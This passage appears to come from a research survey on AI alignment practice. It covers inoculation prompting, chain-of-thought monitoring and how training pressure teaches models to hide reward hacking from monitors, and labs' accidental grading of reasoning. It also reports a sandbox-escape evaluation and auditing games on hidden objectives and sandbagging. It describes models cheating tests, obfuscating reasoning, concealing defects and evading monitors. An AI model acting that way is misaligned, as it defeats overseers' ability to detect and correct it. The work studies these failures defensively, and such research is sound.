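| Avoid designs that must fight the AI | Plausible but unmeasured | The argument is sound, but there is no complete method for following it |
| Never reward cheating | Tied to observed failures | Misalignment rose in runs that learned to cheat and not in the others |
| Train away bad behaviour | Tied to observed failures | It greatly reduces misaligned answers, but some return with the right cue |
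| Filter dangerous material | Tied to observed failures | It can keep out dangerous knowledge, but partial filtering can hide bad behaviour |
| Test in isolation | Tied to observed failures | Agents have attacked outside systems, though nobody can say how much a given barrier lowers the risk |

The Arbital principles have the weakest evidence, partly because they are about systems more capable than any that existed when people wrote them. The practical habits have better evidence, but it comes from current models.

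### Telling a model that cheating is allowed

In October 2025 two groups found that telling a model during training that cheating is allowed could make it cheat less once developers removed the permission. This goes against another common-sense rule, which is never to give such permission because it should make cheating more common and might lead the model to conclude that its developers don't mind. In the groups' method, called inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, train the model as usual, and leave the instruction out when people use the model.

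In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2, a small open model, on programming solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown. In some runs, the training instructions included an "inoculation prompt" that asked for code that would pass that test and fail on other inputs. When later given ordinary instructions, models trained with two of the four inoculation prompts wrote correct programs more often than the model had before training. They had apparently learned to write code and follow instructions without picking up the habit of cheating. Training with instructions on unrelated matters, such as avoiding C#, worked much worse.

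The other group, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), whose paper has the same main title, worked on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, all of which caused wider misalignment. Adding the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated this wider misalignment in each case. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

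Tan and colleagues also tested a placebo. A prompt saying that the model's code often contained subtle errors worked, but a very similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors had no such effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports results for three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, two of which had received pretraining meant to make them more aligned. Strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment by about the same amount in all three, from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%.

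### Why permission might help

Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the bad behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less. The arithmetic of training shows how this could work. When a model learns from an example, the push on its score for the correct next token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gave that token. Suppose a cheating solution depends on one token. If the model gives that token a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98. If telling the model to cheat in the prompt raises the probability to 0.7, the push is only 0.3, so the example does less to make the model cheat in general.

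By this account, prompts that bring out more of the bad behaviour before training should inoculate better. Wichers and colleagues tested this and suggest it as a rule of thumb for choosing prompts. In four of their five cases the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90, accounting for between about a third and four-fifths of the variation. The rule failed for Qwen 2 on programming, where none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet some inoculated well. It can also fail to predict large effects of wording. On a mathematics task, telling a model to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct reduced its tendency to agree with mistakes, but the method worked much less well when "respond" replaced "behave".

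As with batch normalization, the method worked before anyone had settled why. Some of the researchers at first expected that permission to cheat would preserve the model's obedience, since a model that cheats when asked is only following instructions. In *Inoculation prompting*, an online discussion of the work, a project member wrote that the prompt more likely works by making the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

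A less favourable explanation is that the model ties everything it learns to the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) repeated seven of the earlier experiments, mostly with weaker models. Irrelevant prompts sometimes suppressed bad behaviour too, and a fixed inoculation prompt often suppressed good behaviour that developers wanted to keep. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings often restored the good behaviour, but in the experiments on insecure code and reward hacking it also removed most of the protection against wider misalignment.

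The placebo results show that the meaning of the prompt matters, so this can't be the whole explanation. But an experiment that compares only one inoculation prompt with no prompt will probably make the method look more selective than it is.

### What happened in later tests

The 2025 papers used fine-tuning on fixed examples, but developers also needed to know whether inoculation works in RL, where models discover cheating for themselves. Anthropic had reported that it does, and Jose and Stastny found the same with their programming problems. Models that were given permission to cheat still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit in a similar experiment with other models.

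Jose and Stastny also tried giving models permission to cheat before RL. They trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests, then ran RL without any permission in the prompt. When questioned, the models approved of cheating, and they defended that view when challenged. But all four runs ended with higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55) than any of the five runs with neither documents nor permission (0.25 to 0.36). If the documents made no difference, the chance of these runs getting the four highest scores would be 1 in 126. A developer who had only asked the models about their beliefs would have expected the documents to help.

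O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had more success with an invented word. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters on documents about AIs that misbehave only in a special mode named by that word. They then trained it to give risky advice while its instructions said it was in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not the documents. Misalignment on other subjects fell from 41% to 17%. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on risky advice and about as well on other subjects.

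Inoculation may also be unsuited to some faults, such as sycophancy. A model that stops agreeing with a user's mistake still has to correct it. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* retested the mathematics task with problems designed to rule out shortcuts, and inoculated models rarely gave a genuine correction.

### The behaviour that inoculation leaves behind

An inoculated model can still misbehave if something reminds it of the training prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched facts about Hitler, such as a favourite composer, mixed with ordinary data. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They measured how often it then gave its name as Hitler, and how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions:

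| | No inoculation | Inoculated, prompt removed | Inoculated, prompt restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave its name as Hitler | 31% | 1% or less in 7 of 10 runs | Nearly 100% |
| Misaligned answers | 11% | 6% | 13% |

Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often made the persona return. Models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt also gave misaligned answers when a system prompt described them as honest or truth-seeking. Those prompts had no such effect on the original model, so someone writing harmless instructions for a product could accidentally trigger the behaviour.

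The problem may be smaller in RL, where a model learns from its own outputs. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had written to trivia questions. When the exact inoculation prompt from training was restored, about 12% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with about 22% when another model had written the training answers. Prompts with similar or opposite wording no longer triggered misaligned answers. But Qwen3 improved little when trained on its own answers.

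Researchers are looking for ways to predict and remove these triggers. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it produces internal activity similar to the inoculation prompt's, and this similarity predicts the effect better than similarity in wording. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, in which developers restore the inoculation prompt and train the model to answer as if the prompt were absent.

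The rule against rewarding cheating still holds, even though inoculation has overturned the rule against permitting it. The inoculated models in Jose and Stastny's experiment still cheated on nearly every problem, while models trained without loopholes had nothing to gain from cheating. Developers who can close a loophole should therefore close it. Permission is useful for loopholes they can't find or that are impractical to fix, and developers who use it need to test the finished model with prompts like those used in training.

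Permission may also make a model easier to misuse. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when someone asked for it. One of the two, Qwen 2.5, also became more likely to follow harmful instructions in general.

### Do rules learned on weaker systems carry over?

Every experiment on inoculation used models that their developers could switch off and retrain. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that rules learned in these conditions will break when an AI becomes able to deceive or overpower its developers, who won't get a second try if it is misaligned. In *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, argues more hopefully that developers don't need a perfect method if they have many imperfect checks and can correct a misaligned model quickly.

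Engineers have often succeeded by correcting mistakes. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (adamShimi, 2022) describes how engineers kept testing and changing parts of the Apollo moon rockets until they stopped breaking. An alignment researcher can't use this method for a failure that ends in catastrophe. adamShimi concludes that researchers must either solve the problem before they run a system that could fail this way or find a guarantee that they can experiment safely. Bowman's checks could be seen as an attempt at such a guarantee, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether those checks can be good enough.

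Karnofsky gives four reasons why passing a test is weaker evidence for an AI than for a rocket:

- The AI may have learned to hide bad behaviour, as the cyclist Lance Armstrong hid the use of drugs.
- It may behave well only while people are in control, like King Lear's daughters before they received his kingdom.
- Present systems may lack the abilities that would make later ones dangerous, so testing them is like testing a human medicine on mice.
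- AIs far more capable than people may be so unfamiliar that nobody knows what to test for.

The first problem also affects what happens after a check catches a misaligned model. Suppose that 1,000 training runs produce 900 aligned models and 100 misaligned ones, and a check catches 90 of the misaligned ones. If developers discard those 90, 10 of the remaining 910 models are misaligned, or 1.1%. If they instead retrain the 90 until they pass, and half of these learn to pass the check but stay misaligned, 55 of the 1,000 models are misaligned, or 5.5%. Every remaining model passes the check in both cases. Fast correction is therefore safer when developers look for the cause of a failure than when they retrain the model until the warning disappears. The same concern applies to training on a model's written reasoning.

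Adding checks helps if they fail on different models, but layered safeguards often fail together, and an AI trying to deceive its developers could cause several to fail at once. Frequent correction doesn't help after an irreversible failure. If each new generation of models had a 1% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one in 20 generations would be about 18%.

The argument that there will be no second try also has a weak point. It is true by definition of a failure that ends human control, but developers may still get useful warning beforehand. When Karnofsky wrote, systems were too limited to show much of the deception that worried safety researchers. Since then, researchers have produced models that try to undermine monitoring, and can study them while they are still easy to control. Researchers also published a detailed account of the hidden triggers within about six months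 of the first inoculation papers, which is the kind of quick correction that Bowman's approach requires.

That example is less encouraging than it first appears, because Dubiński and colleagues knew what bad data they had put into each model and therefore which cues to try. A developer training on trillions of tokens of mixed data usually won't have that knowledge. Their models also had no evident plan to conceal anything, and a deceptive model could be harder to expose.

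There is also direct evidence that alignment methods can fail to carry over between model sizes. O'Brien and colleagues got good results with their invented word at 120 billion parameters, but not reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion, even within one family of models. They suspect the training settings caused this. None of these models had overpowered anyone, so the result supports the general warning about applying a rule beyond the conditions where it was tested, but it doesn't confirm the particular failure that Yudkowsky and Soares predict.

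*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers a way to narrow the disagreement by arguing that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets, including those in which it could go rogue, not in every imaginable situation. This makes the task smaller, but developers would still have to succeed on the "first safety-critical try", and the argument provides no extra protection against an AI that fakes its motives.

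Neither side has enough evidence to settle the matter. Karnofsky has little sympathy for anyone who puts the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. The case for using many imperfect checks is strongest for systems that can't yet cause irreversible harm, where it is consistent with most engineering experience. It weakens as systems become more capable, because the same checks must catch more skilful deception and a miss does more damage.

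Developers can also make matters worse by trusting their own successes. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) warn that alignment work may create a false sense of security that leads people to skip other precautions. They recommend that researchers say whether a method is likely to keep working as AI systems become more capable, and that developers preserve the ability to change or withdraw a system after release. Bowman's approach depends on being able to withdraw systems, but this would be of little use against an AI that could prevent its own withdrawal, which is the case Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

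## Should developers avoid training on a model's written reasoning?

Developers who rely on many imperfect checks need those checks to keep working, and one of the most useful is reading a model's chain of thought. To protect this check, OpenAI prohibits, during RL, any reward or punishment for what the model writes in its reasoning. Other developers also try to follow this rule.

Punishing a model for writing that it will skip the tests may remove the words and leave the cheating. Suppose that a model makes 100 attempts at a programming task. It solves 20 honestly, cheats in 70 after writing that it will, and cheats in 10 without mentioning it. A monitor reads only the reasoning, and training rewards every attempt that passes the tests without alerting the monitor. The honest attempts and the silent cheats both earn the reward, so both become more common. If they replace all the other attempts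 and stay in the same proportion to each other, the model ends up cheating in a third of its attempts instead of four-fifths, but the monitor, which used to catch seven out of eight cheats, now catches none. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with clean-looking reasoning as the proxy for good behaviour.

The prohibition reversed some older advice. A model rewarded only for right answers can learn to reach them by bad reasoning, so researchers had recommended rewarding sound reasoning steps as well. The research organization Ought described this approach as "safety by construction".

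### OpenAI's experiment of March 2025

The main evidence for the rule comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues. They first measured what developers would lose if a model's reasoning became useless to a monitor. While OpenAI was training its most advanced model at the time, the researchers used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to look for cheating on programming tasks. The model in training had found two tricks for avoiding the tests, and the researchers could later find every use of them with a simple text search.

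| What the monitor read | First trick caught | Second trick caught | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The monitor missed 40% of cheats without the reasoning and 5% with it. Reading the reasoning also raised the number of alerts that matched neither trick from about 14 to about 28 per 100 uses of the tricks. Some of those alerts may have been correct, because the monitor was looking for any kind of cheating.

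For the second experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model on programming tasks in which it could edit the tests, although it was instructed not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if the program passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The model cheated more as training went on, and its written reasoning showed this plainly. By halfway through training, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly every case.

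They then trained the model again and rewarded it only if it passed the tests and did not alert the monitor. This model wrote more correct programs and cheated less than the first. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of the cheating.

Early in training, the penalized model produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized one and cheated no more often. The researchers also used the monitor to discard flagged attempts and keep the first one it accepted. Among these accepted attempts, cheating by the penalized model rose quickly from about a quarter of the way through training, while cheating by the other model stayed low. Stopping the penalty before that point might preserve its benefits, but a developer would need to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could tell only because they had built tasks with a cheat that a program could recognize.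 On ordinary tasks, a developer would see the alerts disappear without knowing whether the cheating had stopped too.

The experiment involved only simple cheats, and a monitor that also read the model's actions might have spotted many of them. Baker and colleagues thought a model might find complicated cheats much harder to carry out without reasoning about them openly. Their result strongly supports the claim that a direct penalty can ruin a monitor, but it is weak evidence about how much pressure of a milder kind would do the same.

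### What the rule costs

Developers have several reasons to break the rule. If they show the chain of thought to users, it has to meet the same content policies as the answers. Long reasoning is expensive, so they would like to reward shorter reasoning. Penalizing bad reasoning can also improve a model's behaviour for a time, as the early part of the experiment showed. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users a summary written by a separate model, which solves the first problem. For the others, developers may have to accept a slightly weaker or more expensive model, a sacrifice Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax".

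Four months later, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). They called monitorability a new and fragile opportunity and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it. This advice is broader than the prohibition because it covers any decision that could make reasoning harder to monitor, but it is weaker because developers only have to consider the effect.

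The joint paper's long author list makes the evidence look more varied than it was. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) traces the description "fragile" to the concern that any pressure on the reasoning may make it misleading, and cites Baker and colleagues for this concern. The joint paper is therefore better evidence of how widely researchers accepted the 2025 result than of whether it holds elsewhere.

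### Breaking the rule by accident

In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had accidentally broken the rule. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in less than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end of training. Before that, Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4, apparently because its staff had no clear policy on whether to avoid doing so.

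Redwood, an AI safety research organization, thought that someone could have caught the large error in a few hours by reading 100 random examples of what the reward function received. If 8% of examples are faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would find an error affecting 0.01% of examples only about 1% of the time. For errors that small, Redwood suggested an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a sample of episodes and checks whether the score changes.

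In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning hidden from graders, the language models that read and score attempts during RL. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, ran it on past training, and found that graders had seen the reasoning there too. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. People inside and outside OpenAI had therefore believed, wrongly and for several model generations, that the company was following the rule.

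OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It kept its policy because it still expects that enough pressure on the reasoning would do damage.

### What OpenAI's null result could detect

OpenAI sent a draft to Redwood and revised it in response to criticism. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI in its assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news had raised about the models.

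There are three kinds of evidence. First, OpenAI compared scores from graders that saw the reasoning with scores from graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as scores from two graders that both lacked the reasoning but had slightly different instructions. This rules out a large effect on the scores. But if rewording the instructions alone changes 3% of scores, as Redwood thought plausible, the comparison can't show whether seeing the reasoning changes another 1%.

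Second, a standard measure of monitorability stayed about the same during the affected training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the measure unaffected, but it did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking. The measure, from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, multiplies the share of misbehaviour that a monitor catches by the share of good behaviour that it correctly clears. If a monitor catches 900 of 1,000 bad attempts and clears 95% of the good ones, the result is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. If training then removes the telltale words from one of those 900 attempts and the monitor misses it, the result falls to about 0.854. That drop is far smaller than the chance variation between two samples of that size. The measure can therefore reveal a general decline, but it can easily miss the loss of something that models rarely write.

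Third, OpenAI deliberately graded reasoning in several experiments and found that various amounts of RL did not change certain features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the features OpenAI tested. But other features might change faster, and OpenAI had not tested the one that most interested Redwood, rare admissions of bad goals.

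Redwood illustrated the gap with a scenario. Suppose that in 0.1% of the attempts that the faulty grader scored, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote that it wanted power for itself, and that the grader marked down only those attempts. The affected share of all attempts would be

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 1.5 in 100,000. The model could learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and none of OpenAI's published measurements would reveal it.

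Whether so few attempts could teach a model anything depends on how much RL there was, which OpenAI treats as a trade secret. Redwood guessed that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If so, and if attempts are of similar length, the scenario affects about 150 million tokens. Redwood argued that even a tiny fraction of such a run could exceed the RL in almost any published research on how quickly monitorability declines. However, its page gives the fraction as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, when it should be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since nobody outside OpenAI knows the size of the run.

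Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed such statements. Even if it had, the reasoning would probably still reveal harmful plans, so monitors could continue to block harmful actions. But developers would lose evidence about the model's goals, and they might pass the fault on to later models trained on its outputs.

The reviewer's confidence also depended on trusting OpenAI. Some of the post's claims rest on data that OpenAI did not share, so the post would not convince a reader who assumes the company chose its evidence to reassure people. Redwood asked in particular for the average difference between the scores given with and without the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores. This would show roughly how much pressure training had put on the written reasoning.

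The accident also tested the rule less severely than the 2025 experiment, in which Baker and colleagues penalized every attempt whose reasoning alerted a monitor. OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning, but their scores hardly depended on it. A developer can conclude that a small amount of accidental exposure probably does little general damage, but not that punishing bad reasoning on purpose is safe.

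### How reasoning can become less useful anyway

Developers can obey the rule perfectly and still lose monitorability. One reason is that training on answers also shapes the reasoning. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that this has affected Anthropic's models more than the accidents did, because they don't separate the two sharply and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. Greenblatt offers this as a guess, but experiments have shown similar effects:

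- Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that training on outputs alone can make reasoning misleading, and that the effect can spread to tasks outside the training.
- Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that read its reasoning and a threat of shutdown. Nobody graded the reasoning, and the documents contained no examples of misleading reasoning, but the model's reasoning became less open about the concealment.
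- Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI compared two RL runs in which models learned to cheat. One run included a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and its reasoning no longer matched its actions. In the run without the penalty, the reasoning matched. With only one run of each kind, the difference may be partly due to chance.

A more basic limit is that a rule about RL can't stop better pretraining from reducing a model's need to write out its reasoning. A monitor can learn from written reasoning either because the model needs to write out its steps to do a hard task or because it simply tends to write them. Redwood thinks that training on the reasoning mostly changes the tendency.

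OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing if their base model (the model after pretraining) had lower perplexity, a measure of uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved reasoning without writing. RL and training on text from other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI considers both measures imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

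Pretraining is meant to lower perplexity, so developers could avoid this loss only by giving up better base models, a far larger sacrifice than the one Baker and colleagues had in mind. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence of the same relationship and asks every leading company to publish its own figures.

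Evidence from earlier in 2026 was more reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on over 13,000 tasks, each with an instruction about the reasoning itself, such as to use only lowercase letters. No leading model complied more than 15.4% of the time. In one small model, RL on mathematics cut compliance by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI warned that it didn't know why models' control over their reasoning was low or whether it would stay low. The November study found that RL can also increase this control, so developers can't assume that more RL will keep it low.

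In December AISI reported that several properties that monitoring depends on were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models had been about six minutes. Newer models were also better at keeping things out of their reasoning when testers told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only under explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in ordinary use.

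If reasoning stops being informative, developers have to monitor actions instead, and AISI found that this was getting harder too. It asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

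The rule is still worth keeping. As models need to write out less of their reasoning, monitors depend more on their tendency to write it out anyway, and grading the reasoning could weaken that tendency. But a developer who reports only that nobody graded the reasoning has given little evidence that a monitor will work on the finished model.

### Training a model to be easier to monitor

The loss may be partly reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards reasoning that is informative about what the model does next. This stage uses no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

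For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought and an output after each. Call the prompt x, one of the chains z and the output that followed it o. Apart from an adjustment for the length of the output, the reward for that chain is

ln [ p(o given x and z) / average of p(o given x and each chain) ]

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain, and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is ln(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the model writes the same bland text every time, the output is equally likely after every chain and the reward is ln 1, which is 0.

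Two further features reduce the risk of bad side effects. Chains in the most informative quarter all get the same reward, so training concentrates on the least informative ones. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without it, the model could earn rewards by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Anwar and colleagues tried the method on models whose reasoning had already become less useful. One was a small model that other training had taught to cheat on programming tasks without alerting a monitor. Another was a copy of Haskins and colleagues' model, which denied product defects.

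| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Programming** | | |
| Attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheats that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Correct programs | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| **Product defects** | | |
| Defects denied | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheats fell from about 851 to 167 per 1,000 programming attempts, and undetected denials fell from about 336 to 17 per 1,000 conversations about a defective product. Much of the improvement came from better behaviour, although the reward did not explicitly include honesty. In the programming case, the model mostly shifted towards reasoning that already tended to come before correct code. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats.

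The third model had been rewarded for short reasoning, one of the temptations that Baker and colleagues described. On a set of science questions, the new training restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it restored only 24%. The method also helped models that had not lost monitorability. On three safety benchmarks, a small monitor's accuracy at predicting their unsafe answers rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. However, the reasoning sometimes became much longer, growing in one test from about 33 sentences to 61, so this approach also has a monitorability tax.

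More informative reasoning isn't always informative about the right thing. The earlier paper on information theory, by some of the same researchers, sets this out with the chain rule for information:

information about the whole output = information about property Y + information about the rest of the output

Y could be whether the program cheats. Training increases the left-hand side. If the left-hand side rises from 5 bits to 8 while the information about cheating falls from 1 bit to half a bit, the reward goes up and the monitor gets worse. The paper rules this out by assuming that training never removes information. Developers can't be sure that assumption holds, although the monitors in these experiments did improve.

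Taken literally, the prohibition forbids this method, because the method rewards the text of the chain of thought. But it doesn't reward the model for looking innocent to a monitor, which is what caused the damage in 2025. A narrower rule, against rewarding reasoning for how acceptable it looks, would fit both results. The evidence for narrowing the prohibition is still thin, because Anwar and colleagues mostly repaired faults that researchers had created on purpose. They haven't yet tested whether the gains carry over to stronger agents or survive later training that puts pressure on the reasoning.

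## How should a rule be tested before people rely on it?

Developers who want to narrow the prohibition on grading a model's reasoning, or to rely on it as it stands, need a test that could prove them wrong. Take a simpler rule, that a second AI model must approve every command before an agent runs it. A developer could test it in six steps:

1. Write down the rule's scope and supposed mechanism. The developer might expect the rule to work for agents that write software, because the reviewing model can recognize a harmful command from its text.
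2. Say in advance what would count against the rule, such as the reviewer approving more than 5 in 100 harmful commands.
3. Find a comparison set. A list of blocked commands isn't enough without records of agents that worked without a reviewer and of commands that did damage.
4. Check that the measurement could detect a failure, for example by slipping known harmful commands in among the ordinary ones.
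5. Remove the rule and see what changes, by running the same tasks in a sandbox with and without the reviewer.
6. Repeat the test on larger or newer systems.

Developers of general-purpose AI often skip the first step. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that a model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risks without defining the conditions in which it should behave properly. Makers of self-driving cars already define such conditions, and Khlaaf recommends that AI developers do the same. Writing down why a rule should work also helps the developer predict where it will fail. For example, a reviewer that judges commands by their text will probably miss a harmless-looking command that starts a harmful program.

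The second step stops people from changing the definition of failure afterward, as Petroski could with the prediction about bridges. The third step provides a record of how the rejected candidates would have done, which chemists lack for the Rule of Five.

Testing a rule by removing it can take a lot of data. Suppose that agents do damage in 2% of tasks without the reviewer and in 1% with it. The developer needs about 2,300 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 0.02% and 0.01%, each group needs about 235,000 tasks. The developer may also find that other safeguards already provide the same protection, as Yang did when adding fixed rules to a set of AI judges.

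The last step matters because a good result on one system may not carry over to the next, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their invented word.

### What a clean result is worth

A test's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it detects. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a rule is failing, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Among 100 rules in this position, 20 are failing:

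| | Test with 90% sensitivity | Test with 30% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Failing rules that the test catches | 18 | 6 |
| Failing rules that pass | 2 | 14 |
| Working rules that pass | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that a rule that passed is failing | 2/82, or 2.4% | 14/94, or 14.9% |

In general, if d is the initial chance of failure and s is the sensitivity, a clean result leaves a doubt of

d(1 − s) / [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)]

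Both developers can truthfully report that they found no problem, but the second has learned very little. Running the weak test seven times would be slightly more likely to catch the failure than running the strong one once, since the chance of missing it every time is 0.7⁷, or about 0.08. This holds only if each run has an independent chance of catching the failure. Repeating the test doesn't help if it can't detect that kind of failure at all.

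Low sensitivity also weakens the 3/n bound, which assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice 30% of failures, n clean trials show only that the failure rate is probably below 10/n.

A test can be sensitive to one kind of failure and nearly insensitive to another, as OpenAI's measure of monitorability was. Developers therefore need to estimate a test's sensitivity separately for each failure that worries them.

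### Which mistake to prefer

How much doubt about a rule developers should accept depends on what they would lose by trusting a bad rule or rejecting a good one. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, expects AI that matches people's general abilities (AGI) to end in either great success or catastrophe, with little in between. Rejecting a good alignment method would then only delay the benefits, while trusting a bad one could be disastrous. Worley concludes that researchers should prefer the first mistake, other things being equal.

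Suppose that trusting a bad rule is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. By the formula B/(B + G), developers should be more than 95% sure of the rule before relying on it. A clean result from the strong test is enough, because it makes them 97.6% sure, but a clean result from the weak test makes them only 85% sure.

Worley also recommends that researchers make as few assumptions as possible and choose them by asking what would happen if they were wrong. An AI built to assume that moral facts exist might adopt the Golden Rule as one of them. If Alice wants to eat cake and wants nobody else to have any, the AI could conclude that Alice should go without too. An AI built to remain unsure about moral facts could more easily correct itself. Each additional assumption adds risk. If a method depends on five independent assumptions, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are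 true is only 77%.

The weak point in Worley's argument is that rejecting a good method could lead to disaster as well as delay, if a competitor or the developer then uses a worse one. If wrongly rejecting a rule were a fifth as bad as wrongly trusting it, the required confidence would fall to 83%, and the weak test would be enough. Worley's preference is most convincing when developers can wait, or can keep following the rule as a precaution without counting on it.

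### Planting a fault and looking for it

The most direct way to estimate a test's sensitivity is to plant a fault and see whether the testers find it. In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden fault, and others investigate without knowing what the fault is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how developers scored it, then trained it to hide this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective.

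Only four teams were tested, so although three succeeded, the true success rate of such teams could be as low as about 25% at the usual 95% confidence, even for this one model. The game also didn't show how often the teams would accuse a healthy model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models that behaved oddly alongside models that deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors misclassified most of the models and wrongly accused harmless ones.

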